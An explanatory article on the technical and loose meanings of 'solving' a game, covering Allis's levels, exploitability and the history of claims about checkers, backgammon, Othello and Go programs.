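# When is a game solved? Claims that AI has solved or mastered games, and how they have been overstated

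## What does it mean to solve a game?

In game theory and computer science, a game is solved once someone has worked out how it ends if neither player makes a mistake. Tic-tac-toe, for example, always ends in a draw when both sides play correctly. Newspapers, and quite often AI researchers, use the word more loosely. When they say a program has "solved", "mastered" or "conquered" chess, Go, poker or a video game, they may mean a mathematical proof, a run of victories over champions, or an average score above a threshold that a software developer chose. A program can beat every living human at a game that nobody has solved. In one accepted sense of the word, a mathematician can also solve a game without knowing which moves to play.

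### The value of a game and Allis's levels

The strict meaning rests on the *game-theoretic value*: the result of a game (win, loss or draw) when both sides play perfectly. The idea fits most neatly where two players take turns, one player's gain is the other's loss, luck plays no part and both players can see everything, as in chess, checkers and Go. To find the value one works backwards. The rules settle the value of every finished position. One move earlier, the player to move has a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins, and otherwise a draw. Scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for whoever is about to move, Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the rule for an unfinished position as

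$$V(p) = \max_{m}\,-V(p \cdot m)$$

where $p \cdot m$ is the position that move $m$ produces. The minus sign is there because the turn has passed to the opponent. Applying the rule again and again carries the values back to the starting position. *Perfect play* means choosing, in every position, a move that keeps the value.

How much of this does one have to know before calling the game solved? There was no consensus when Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, separated three levels that researchers still use:

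- *Ultra-weakly solved*: someone has determined the value of the starting position.
- *Weakly solved*: someone has also found a strategy that secures at least that value from the start, for either player, with reasonable computing resources.
- *Strongly solved*: someone has found perfect play from every legal position, again with reasonable resources.

Tic-tac-toe shows how a weak solution differs from a strong one. Suppose X opens in the centre and O answers in the top middle square, which is a mistake. X can now take the top left corner, threatening to complete a diagonal, and O has to block at the bottom right. X then takes the bottom left corner and threatens both the left column and the other diagonal, and O can block only one of them. A strong solution must include this win, because it covers every position. A weak solution only has to guarantee a draw, so it may miss the win and play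 on to a draw.

Without the clause about resources, chess would already count as solved, because a computer could in principle search every possible line of play to the end. In practice, nobody could ever run that search. Allis had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move, and admitted that the exact allowance was open to argument.

Hex is at the bottom level for a different reason. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so the game cannot end in a draw and one of the players must have a winning strategy. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) gives John Nash's proof that it is the first player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere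 and follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy ever called for the cell that already held the extra stone, the first player could place a stone somewhere else, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

The argument works on a board of any size but does not identify any winning moves. Finding those takes computation, which has so far succeeded only on small boards. Müller (2023), in the survey talk *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, lists results for all opening moves up to the 9×9 board and for the centre opening on 10×10. People usually play on boards of size 11, 13 or 19, according to *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), which gives 10 as the largest size with a known winning strategy. Small boards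 also still have open questions. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, only recently settled a 2004 conjecture by proving that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee on a 5×5 board has seven stones.

Whether Hex is solved depends on the definition. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, call a game solved if its value is known, which would include Hex on every board. Allis reserved "solved" for games that are at least weakly solved, because he held that a program said to have solved a game ought to be able to play it. A weak solution guarantees little more than that the program never loses a match in which it plays each side equally often. If the first player wins with perfect play, the program can play the second player's side arbitrarily badly. Allis's usage has mostly prevailed, and Epstein (2022) observes in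 *Playing for More than the Win* that when a game is announced as "solved", this typically means weakly solved.

*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) added a further level, *ultra-strongly solved*, for a strongly solved game in which one also knows how to improve the chances of beating the game-theoretic value against a fallible opponent. In tic-tac-toe, for example, every opening move leads to a draw with perfect play. After a corner opening, only one of the eight replies (the centre) holds the draw, while after a centre opening any of the four corners does. Someone who replies at random makes a losing move seven times in eight against the corner and four times in eight against the centre, so the corner is the better practical choice. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay, 2014) does this kind of calculation for a much larger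 game.

Takizawa's own addition, *semi-strongly solved*, sits between weak and strong. It covers every position that can arise when one side follows a fixed perfect strategy and the other side plays anything at all. An engine with such a solution exploits each mistake as it happens, without needing to know about positions that its own play would never allow. For Connect Four, that came to 9,074 times fewer positions than a full strong solution covers. (Takizawa used an existing strong solution to pick out the positions, so the figure measures the size of the result and not the work of finding it from scratch.)

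### Games with hidden information

In rock-paper-scissors no move is perfect, because a player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who notices. The same is true of poker and other *hidden-information games*, in which players cannot see everything relevant, so good players of these games have to randomise. Heule and Rothkrantz exclude such games, along with games of chance, because in their view the game-theoretic value cannot be computed for them. That is true if the value has to be a fixed win, loss or draw. But when two players have opposed interests, the game still has an average value, which is what each side would earn per game, over very many games, if both played perfectly.

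The counterpart of perfect play here is an *equilibrium* strategy. A pair of strategies forms an equilibrium (often called a Nash equilibrium) when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, any move against this strategy wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, so it earns zero on average, which is the value of the game.

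*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard: it is how much the strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beating it. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) has a convenient example, a player who has thrown rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds. Suppose those are the player's true probabilities. The average gain per round from each possible reply is then:

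| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 15% | 60% | −0.45 |
| Paper | 25% | 15% | +0.10 |
| Scissors | 60% | 25% | +0.35 |

The best reply is to throw scissors every time, and the player's exploitability is 0.35 points a round. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Always throwing scissors is the best response to this player for as long as the player keeps the same habits. But it has an exploitability of one point a round, since the opponent can switch to rock. *StratFormer* (2026) makes the general point that a best response can become highly exploitable if the assumptions about the opponent are wrong. A compromise is to throw scissors half the time and play the equilibrium the other half, which gains 0.175 points a round against the biased player and loses at most 0.5 a round against a perfectly prepared one.

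*Student of Games* (2021) describes an equilibrium as "perfect defence", meaning that it does not lose on average against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors it also wins nothing on average, even against the 25/60/15 player, much as a weak solution of tic-tac-toe can settle for a draw after O makes a losing mistake. In more complex games, an equilibrium strategy can profit when the opponent makes mistakes. The guarantee loses much of its meaning with more than two players, which matters for any claim about poker at a full table.

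Exploitability also cannot be measured from a record of results. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time, as the equilibrium prescribes, but loses every round to an opponent who has spotted the pattern. Measuring exploitability requires computing the best response, or at least searching hard for a good one. This is routine in small games. *StratFormer*, for example, uses a two-player poker game with a six-card deck, and its equilibrium calculation ran for a million rounds until exploitability fell below 0.000001. The result is very small but not exactly zero, so whether such a game counts as solved depends partly on how much exploitability is acceptable.

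### How programs learn and look ahead

Most of the programs behind recent claims combine a few techniques, and none of these techniques is itself a way of proving anything.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by reward. At each step the program, or "agent", receives an observation (the board, or the pixels on a screen), takes an action and gets a number back as its reward. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual setup, in which training is divided into a series of episodes, such as single games, and the aim is to reach the highest expected total reward per episode in as few episodes as possible. In a board game the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program learns from the situations it meets in training, so it can earn a high average reward and still play terribly in situations that rarely came up.

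In *self-play*, a program plays against a copy of itself, so it never runs out of games and always has an opponent of about its own strength. Epstein recounts that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, drew training examples from games against itself. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a top-ranked professional in 2016, first learned from 30 million expert examples and then trained by self-play alone. A known weakness of self-play is that a program can cycle through strategies without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switches to whatever beats its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It beats its previous version each time but never reaches the equilibrium.

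A program using *tree search* looks ahead by considering its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, which gives a branching tree of positions. It usually cannot reach the end of the game, so it stops partway, estimates how good the positions it has reached are, and passes the estimates back up the tree. These estimates can miss trouble one move later. The oldest shortcut, alpha-beta search, drops a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. Modern Go programs measure their search in *visits*, the number of positions they examine per move. A program generally plays better with more visits, so a claim about its strength is incomplete without that number.

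Search can also produce proofs, but this takes far more work than playing. Müller explains that a program that only plays can consider a few promising moves for each side, while a solver must consider every move for the losing side, however silly. The solver needs to find only one winning move in a won position, so in the best case a proof visits roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree. For a game with ten legal moves per turn that lasts twenty turns, that means about $10^{10}$ positions instead of $10^{20}$. Even with this saving, most popular games remain out of reach.

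### Looser uses of the word

Schaeffer and Lake distinguished three ways of solving checkers. The game is *publicly solved* when the public believes it is solved, which happened after a program won a single game in 1962, decades before anyone had actually solved it. It is *practically solved* when a program plays better than any human but not perfectly, and *provably solved* when a proof establishes the game's value and a strategy for achieving it. In 1996 they judged that Chinook, the program built by a team Schaeffer led, was solving checkers practically and that a proof was near.

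When people in AI say that "chess is solved", they nearly always mean that it is practically solved. Chess programs are *superhuman*, meaning stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions, but nobody knows whether chess is a draw with perfect play.

In software benchmarks, "solving" a task can mean reaching a set average score, with no opponent involved. In CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, earning one point per time step. In the original version a trial lasts at most 200 steps, and OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a community wiki page, defines "solving" the task as averaging 195 points over 100 consecutive trials. A program can therefore "solve" CartPole while sometimes dropping the pole, for example by balancing it for all 200 steps in ninety trials and dropping it at step 150 in the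 other ten. TensorFlow's tutorial *Playing CartPole with the Actor-Critic method* repeats this definition.

Brockman and colleagues, who introduced the Gym collection of tasks, wanted a simple way to measure how fast a program learns, so they counted the episodes it needed to pass a threshold score. They wrote that the threshold is chosen for each task "in an ad-hoc way", for instance as 90% of the best score from a very heavily trained agent. The wiki calls tasks without a threshold "unsolved", so Pendulum counts as unsolved only because nobody specified a score for it.

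Thresholds also vary. The Farama Foundation's current *Cart Pole* documentation gives 475 out of a possible 500 as the threshold for solving the longer version of the task, whereas *Emergent Models* (2026) requires a consistent score of about 500 on the standard task. Scores can also be miscounted. On the Gym wiki, one user reported an average of 901 on CarRacing, a driving task with a threshold of 900, but had included some bonus points meant only for training, and a retest gave 820.

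### The 2023 argument over "un-solved"

A 2023 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, was titled "Go has been un-solved", using "solved" in its casual rather than technical sense. The post explained *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which reported a flaw in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, that strong human players could exploit.

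Several readers objected. One pointed out that "solved game" already had a technical meaning, and another found the title misleading because Go had never been solved. The post's author replied that AI people often say "chess is solved" when they mean that the problem of making superhuman chess programs is solved, and that after the new result they would have to stop talking about Go that way. The author also argued that the double meaning causes little confusion in practice, because the games that theorists solve are much simpler than the games that AI programs "solve". For example, anyone who heard that Arimaa, a modern board game designed to be hard for computers, had been solved would know which sense was meant.

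That defence works for Arimaa but not for checkers. Chinook had practically solved checkers by 1996, but the proof came only in 2007. In between, "checkers is solved" was true in the practical sense and false in Allis's, and a listener could not tell which the speaker meant. Othello was in that position for even longer, because programs were playing at the level of human champions by 1998 and Takizawa's proof that the game is a draw dates from 2023. A game solved in Allis's sense also stays solved, whereas a claim to be better than all humans can fail the next time somebody plays.

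After readers voted against the title, the author changed it to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. "Superhuman" also needed qualifying. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who found the flaw, told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Exploitability measures the worst case, and a program can win a great many ordinary games against professionals without anyone learning what that is.

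## Why was checkers called solved in 1962?

Checkers got its early reputation as a solved game from a single win by one program. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began writing the program in the early 1950s. According to Stanford University's *Professor Arthur Samuel*, he had the idea in the 1940s, when he wanted to beat the world champion and show what electronic computers could do.

The program looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility, the number of squares a player's pieces can move to. With made-up weights of 2 for mobility and 3 for each piece guarding the back row, a position where the program had four more available squares than its opponent but one fewer guard would score 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5. Samuel and the experts he consulted chose the features, and the program adjusted the weights.

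Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described two ways the program learned. In rote learning, it stored positions and its analysis of them. If a later search stopped at a stored position, the program could reuse the old result and, in effect, look further ahead than it had time to search. In generalisation learning, it kept revising the weights as it played against people and against itself. Rote learning worked best in openings and endgames, and generalisation worked best in the middle game.

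### The game against Nealey

In 1961 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI research papers, asked Samuel for a contribution that would include the program's best game, so he arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The fullest account is in Schaeffer's 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*, which the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes at length. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players", but he did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won that event. Schaeffer and Lake put his highest level at the class below master.

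The game was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row. That let the program reach the far side and gain a king, a piece that can also move backwards. Schaeffer later analysed the position with Chinook and found that only one move would have kept the game a draw. After the move Nealey played, Chinook had to search only eleven plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) to find a forced loss.

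The program then made a serious mistake of its own. On its twenty-fifth move it weakened its back row, and Nealey could have drawn. In his notes on the game, Samuel called this move a masterstroke that made the win certain. Nealey missed the draw, lost, and wrote afterwards that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep". He added that no human had given him such competition since 1954.

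The next year, Nealey and the program played six more games by post, over more than five months. Nealey won one and drew five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a "decisive victory", although it meant that a learning program from the early 1960s had drawn five of six games against a good local player.

### From one win to "unbeatable"

Schaeffer and Lake blame news coverage for turning this one win into a belief that computers were better than all humans at checkers. Their first example is a 1965 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they attribute to "Richard Bellin", though the University of Alberta gives the name as Richard Bellman, the mathematician. Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. This is weaker evidence than Schaeffer and Lake suggest, since he evidently thought the game was not yet solved.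 The proof came in 2007, 32 years later than he forecast.

Later writers were less careful. In 1975 Lynn Steen wrote in *Science News* that computers could "crunch" checkers by looking all the way to the end of the game. By Samuel's own figures, his program could evaluate about 66,000 positions in five minutes, enough to look about ten plies ahead in the ideal case, while the Nealey game lasted 53 plies. In *The Brain: The Last Frontier* (1979), Richard Restak described an improved version of Samuel's program as "virtually unbeatable", even by champions foolhardy enough to challenge it.

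Champions had played the program and won easily, and no account records a win for it. Schaeffer and Lake report that in 1965 it played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. The University of Alberta dates the games to 1966 and adds that IBM sponsored the championship on condition that both men play the program. Samuel, however, wrote in a footnote that Hellman won all four games played by mail but drew one hurried game across the board.

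Samuel did not encourage the legend. In 1967 he wrote that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters", and called himself "not a very good checker player". According to Schaeffer and Lake, he apologised in private letters for the misconception and admitted that he had no idea how to make the program good enough to face the world champion. In May 1977, two years before Restak's book came out, his program played two games against a newer one by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) wrote that neither program had yet beaten the best human players.

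Some of the retellings are still in circulation. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* credits him with a program that played "championship level checkers", and the introductory book *Artificial Intelligence* says the program "easily defeated the Connecticut state champion". IBM is now more careful than it was in 1962. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record against humans "mixed".

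### Did the legend push researchers into chess?

Schaeffer and Lake go further and argue that the one win led AI researchers who might have worked on checkers to switch to chess. They had a stake in this argument because they were trying to get support for a checkers project. Schaeffer recalls that in 1992 he asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down his application the year before, and the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

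Some support comes from outside the Chinook team. Samuel wrote in 1977 that he was pleased by the "renewed interest in programming checkers", which implies that interest had lapsed. In 1985 Truscott, answering an online question from Trissel (1985), said the effort spent on any one of the top five chess programs would have produced a checkers program of world championship strength.

Both remarks show that the effort went into chess, but neither man says the Nealey game was the reason. Chess also had its own appeal. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had published on chess programs in 1958, four years before the game. Hans Berliner, who worked on both chess and backgammon programs, gave most of the credit for the rapid improvement of chess programs in the 1970s to organised competition, which forced programmers to find out how good their programs really were. The legend probably made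 checkers research harder to fund, as Schaeffer found, but it is much less clear that it drew researchers to chess.

### Beating a world champion at backgammon

In the year of Restak's book, a program did beat a world champion, but at backgammon. On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7 points to 1, a day after Villa won the world title. The match was an exhibition with a $5,000 prize, and the title was not at stake. *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979), the Pittsburgh Press report, opens with the words "new champeen", followed immediately by "Well, not exactly."

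Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls. A player can also offer to double the stake, and an opponent who declines loses the game at the current stake. Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, went through the five games:

| Game | Winner | Match score (BKG–Villa) | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG | 2–0 | BKG doubled early and kept its advantage |
| 2 | BKG | 3–0 | Villa declined a double that experts thought he should have accepted |
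| 3 | BKG | 5–0 | BKG wrongly accepted a double, then recovered after Villa rolled badly |
| 4 | Villa | 5–1 | BKG declined a double to protect its lead |
| 5 | BKG | 7–1 | BKG fell behind in the race, then rolled very well |

In the last game, the program rolled 31 more points than Villa over twelve turns each. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 points, so the difference between two players' totals over twelve turns has a standard deviation of about 4.3 × √24 ≈ 21. A given player would lead by 31 or more only about one time in fourteen. Even so, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning before it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces.

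Berliner later analysed the games and found that BKG had missed the best play in 8 of 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the correct play almost every time. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, wrote that Villa was "certainly the better player". He also estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one in three chance of winning a seven-point match against a world-class opponent. Someone exactly as good as Villa would win half the time, so BKG's win was only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player. The win is therefore very weak evidence about which it was. A match to 25 points would have distinguished between the two better.

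Berliner still called the win the most important result so far in contests between machines and humans, and he had reasons. Experts had applauded several of the program's plays, and spectators who came to laugh stayed to watch. But his title claimed only that a program had beaten a world champion, which was true, and he discussed the role of luck in the same paper.

### How Chinook came to be better than any human

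Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started work on Chinook in 1989. A year later, Chinook finished the US Open undefeated, in second place behind the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and so became the first program to qualify to play for a human world championship. By Schaeffer's count in *Marion Tinsley* (1996), Tinsley lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook. In a 1990 game, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better, but it lost. It would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find the reason.

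The governing bodies refused to let a computer play for the title, so Tinsley resigned it and signed up to play Chinook anyway. The governing bodies then created a separate man-machine championship, which Tinsley won in London in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. The score slightly overstates his margin. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reported that Chinook was leading by two wins to one when it froze during the eighteenth game and its team had to resign. Tinsley won the 25th and 39th games over the board.

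The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994. The first six games were draws, although Chinook came close to winning the second. The University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* records that, a minute before the seventh game, Tinsley said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. The next morning he resigned the match and the title, so Chinook became champion without winning a game in the match. Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer the following Tuesday, and he died in April 1995. Schaeffer (2019) still called the victory "bittersweet" and said that Tinsley's words of resignation haunted him.

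The organisers brought in Don Lafferty, the second-best human player, to challenge for the title. He and Chinook won one game each and drew eighteen. The Independent's report, Brown (1994), was headlined "Computer program beats human race at draughts". It describes the six draws, Tinsley's illness and the tied match with Lafferty.

So the 1994 title does not show that Chinook was better than the best human. Its record over a longer period is better evidence. By 1996 it had lost one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world, more than 220 of which were against grandmasters. Schaeffer and Lake regarded checkers as solved in practice because of this record. That year Chinook also won the US Championship by a wide margin, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, and the team retired it.

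Chinook's one loss in 242 games does not by itself show that it was better than Tinsley, who lost seven in what Schaeffer describes as thousands, though many of his games were casual ones against weaker players. Nobody can now know whether the 1996 program would have beaten him. But the claim held up against everyone still playing, and Chinook's developers were not the only ones to say so. When the proof came out in 2007, Alexander Moiseyev, then a reigning world champion, told the reporter Kenneth Chang that people could no longer compete with computers at checkers.

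## What did it take to solve checkers and Othello by proof?

The proof Moiseyev was reacting to, *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Matches could not have established this, because Chinook's record showed only how it did against the people who played it. A proof has to hold against every possible opponent, including one who plays moves that no sensible person would consider.

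Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers is a draw with perfect play. This was hard to prove because the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Even with excellent compression, a table of all their values would need around a million terabytes. The team instead worked backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start until the two searches met.

### Backwards from the end

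Researchers call the backward part retrograde analysis. With one piece on the board there are 120 positions, and whoever owns the piece has won. The program then worked out wins and losses among the 6,972 positions with two pieces from the results it already had, repeating this until it found no more. The remaining positions were draws, because neither side could force a win. It then did the same for three pieces, and so on up to ten.

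The team began in 1989 with databases for positions with up to four pieces and finished the eight-piece databases in 1996. The rest of the problem was still too hard, so they stopped. When they resumed in 2001, newer computers redid those seven years of work in a month, and the team completed the ten-piece databases in 2005. The paper's abstract describes dozens of computers working on checkers "almost continuously" since 1989, but omits the five-year gap.

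The finished databases cover 39 trillion positions, about one in 13 million of all checkers positions, in 237 gigabytes. This was enough because checkers players must capture whenever they can, so play soon reaches ten or fewer pieces. The databases also give the result of positions that would be very hard to solve by searching forward, such as a ten-piece position where forcing the win takes 279 plies.

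### Forwards from the start

For the forward part, a manager program kept a tree of the proof so far and sent positions that still needed an answer to other computers. About 50 computers worked at a time in the final year. Each computer first ran Chinook on its position for about 15 seconds. If Chinook could not settle it, a second program, designed to prove results rather than play well, had 100 seconds. The computer then returned a proven result, a partial one such as "at least a draw", or an estimate.

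The manager used the estimates to decide what to work on next. It first treated any position Chinook rated above a certain score as a win, and completed the proof on that assumption. It then kept raising that score, extending the proof wherever it no longer held, until only proven wins counted. This gave the team an outline of the proof early on, and the final version did not rely on any estimates.

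To solve checkers, the team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. Suppose Black opens 9–13 (players number the squares from 1 to 32). White can answer 22–17, which forces Black to capture, and the search showed that the resulting position is a draw. The team also had to examine White's six other replies, and none of them beats Black, so 9–13 leads to a draw. For Black's six other opening moves, the team only had to show that none wins, and one good White reply was enough to rule out a win for each.

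The same saving recurs at every level of the tree, which gives the square root mentioned earlier. That square root applies to lines of play, not to distinct positions. Schaeffer and colleagues imagined a game of 70 plies, with 23 forced captures and eight choices at every other turn. That makes $8^{47} \approx 3 \times 10^{42}$ lines. The square root is about $2 \times 10^{21}$ (the paper prints $10^{24}$), which is more than the number of positions in checkers because many lines reach the same position.

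So the square root alone would not have been enough. The forward search examined only around 10¹⁴ positions, mainly because it could stop as soon as a line reached the databases. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* dates the completion of the last branches to 27 April 2007. Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, told the magazine that the solver was dumb compared with the best chess programs, which rely on rules of thumb drawn from human play.

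### What the checkers proof leaves out

Checkers is only weakly solved, so the proof guarantees at least a draw with either colour but does not necessarily show how to win after an opponent's losing mistake. The team stored only the top of the proof tree, about ten million positions, because the full tree would have filled tens of terabytes. When someone follows a line past the stored part, the solver takes about two minutes to recompute the rest.

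Schaeffer and colleagues expected some readers to distrust such a long computation. They checked all the results for consistency, had parts of them independently verified, and compared the main lines with published human analysis. They found small errors in the human analysis and none in the computer's. They also argued that a single wrong value forty plies deep would almost certainly not change the final result. That argument doesn't rule out a bug that repeats the same mistake everywhere, so the independent checks are stronger evidence.

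The result also bears on the unfinished match with Tinsley. No human can beat a program that follows the proof, but Tinsley could have drawn every game against it.

A strong solution is possible when the game is small enough. Connect Four players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and try to line up four. According to *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025), James Allen solved the game in 1988, and Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. The first player wins by starting in the centre, though against the best defence the win takes 41 of the 42 discs. John Tromp later stored the result of every position after eight discs, which lets a computer work out the result of any later position in seconds.

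Böck built a table covering all 4.5 trillion Connect Four positions, which researchers had thought infeasible. Building it took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table fills 89.6 gigabytes. Schaeffer and colleagues had called checkers about a million times as complex as Connect Four, based on an estimate that Connect Four has 10¹⁴ positions. By the exact count, checkers has about a hundred million times as many positions.

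### Othello

In 2007 the checkers team named Othello as the next popular game likely to be solved. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, so nobody could build databases that reached far enough back from the end of the game. Takizawa instead used Edax, an existing Othello program by Richard Delorme, which can calculate the exact result of a position with 36 empty squares.

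The proof starts from the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once and leaving out those where the player to move has to pass. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the value of each, and longer on the close ones. From these estimates Takizawa picked 2,587 positions whose values, if he had guessed them correctly, would make the starting position a draw. He then searched ahead from each one to positions with 36 empty squares, again using estimates to choose which ones the proof needed, and had Edax solve those exactly. Whenever an exact result replaced an estimate, the program checked whether the proof now needed other positions. It stopped once the proof no longer relied on any estimate, by which point all 2,587 guesses had been confirmed.

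Edax solved 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, that would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. A lot of the search went into lopsided positions, which a player would ignore as already decided but which could not be left out of the proof. Edax's estimates for these positions were sometimes badly wrong.

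Takizawa described the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because Edax still takes a long time on some positions with 36 empty squares. His program always draws or wins, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's mistake. He has since measured how much searching a weak solution avoids on the smaller 6×6 board. The weak search visited 1.3 billion positions, while an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after more than 4.4 trillion, with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

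The main public challenge came in a thread on a chess programmers' forum, *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023). John Kominek worried that Takizawa had not switched off all the shortcuts that make a playing program fast but can overlook moves, and wrote that "the entire computational proof hinges on it". Delorme replied that Edax already turns such shortcuts off when it solves a position exactly. He then read the modified code and approved it because the change affected only the preliminary searches. On 37 test positions, the old and new versions searched almost the same number of positions. Delorme did not rerun the proof, but Takizawa has published the code and raw results, so others can recompute any part of it.

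The Othello result changes little for players. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello has been solved"), explains that they already assumed that perfect play ends in a draw and that nobody could memorise all the best moves.

### Letting a network guide the proof

The checkers and Othello proofs used the programs Chinook and Edax to predict which positions would matter, then checked those predictions with exact search. Researchers now train neural networks to make these predictions. One test case is 7×7 Killall-Go, where Black starts with two stones and has to capture everything White plays, while White only needs to keep one group alive.

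*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness in networks trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go entirely by self-play. These networks train on games in which both sides play well, but most of a proof consists of refuting bad moves. The networks have seen few of the positions those moves lead to, so their evaluations there can be far off. They also don't favour quick wins over slow ones, although quick wins are usually much easier to prove. The paper's solver therefore uses a network that predicts how much work a proof will take, and keeps training it during the search on games played from the positions the search is working on.

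They tested the solver on 16 three-move openings recommended by experts. Solving all 16 on nine graphics processors took 11.8 days with a fixed network and 2.8 days with continued training. Continued training helped most on the hard openings and was slightly slower on a few of the easiest. The set excludes several openings that neither version could solve within a day.

Storing other kinds of knowledge can also speed up solving. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai et al., 2024) used a database of positions in which neither side can safely capture the other, called *seki*. In the best case, this cut the time to solve a position from more than a day to 482 seconds. The full 7×7 game is still unsolved, and *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) reports only that many experts believe White wins.

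A position counts as solved only when the search has followed it to the end of the game or to something already proved, so a network cannot certify a result, however confident it is. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, use a small learned model to decide which positions their Go solver tries first, which cut the search by a factor of 2.8 compared with a hand-made rule. They point out that any settings of the model would give the same values. A bad model only makes the proof slower, perhaps too slow to finish.

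Rules of thumb that discard moves are riskier. A Go group survives by surrounding empty points called eyes, and players almost never fill in their own. When Kharma and Schintke's solver tries to prove a win for one side, it normally skips some of that side's eye-filling moves. With those moves skipped, it could not prove a win for either side on a board one row high and twelve points long. A full search found a win for Black, in which Black fills an eye and lets White capture three stones. The solver reports a failed proof as "unknown" and never as a loss, so the shortcut did not produce a false result.

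### How far away are chess and Go?

| Game | Positions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | Every position in a table |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly solved, a draw |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | Weakly solved, a draw |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Endgames with up to seven pieces, and some with eight |

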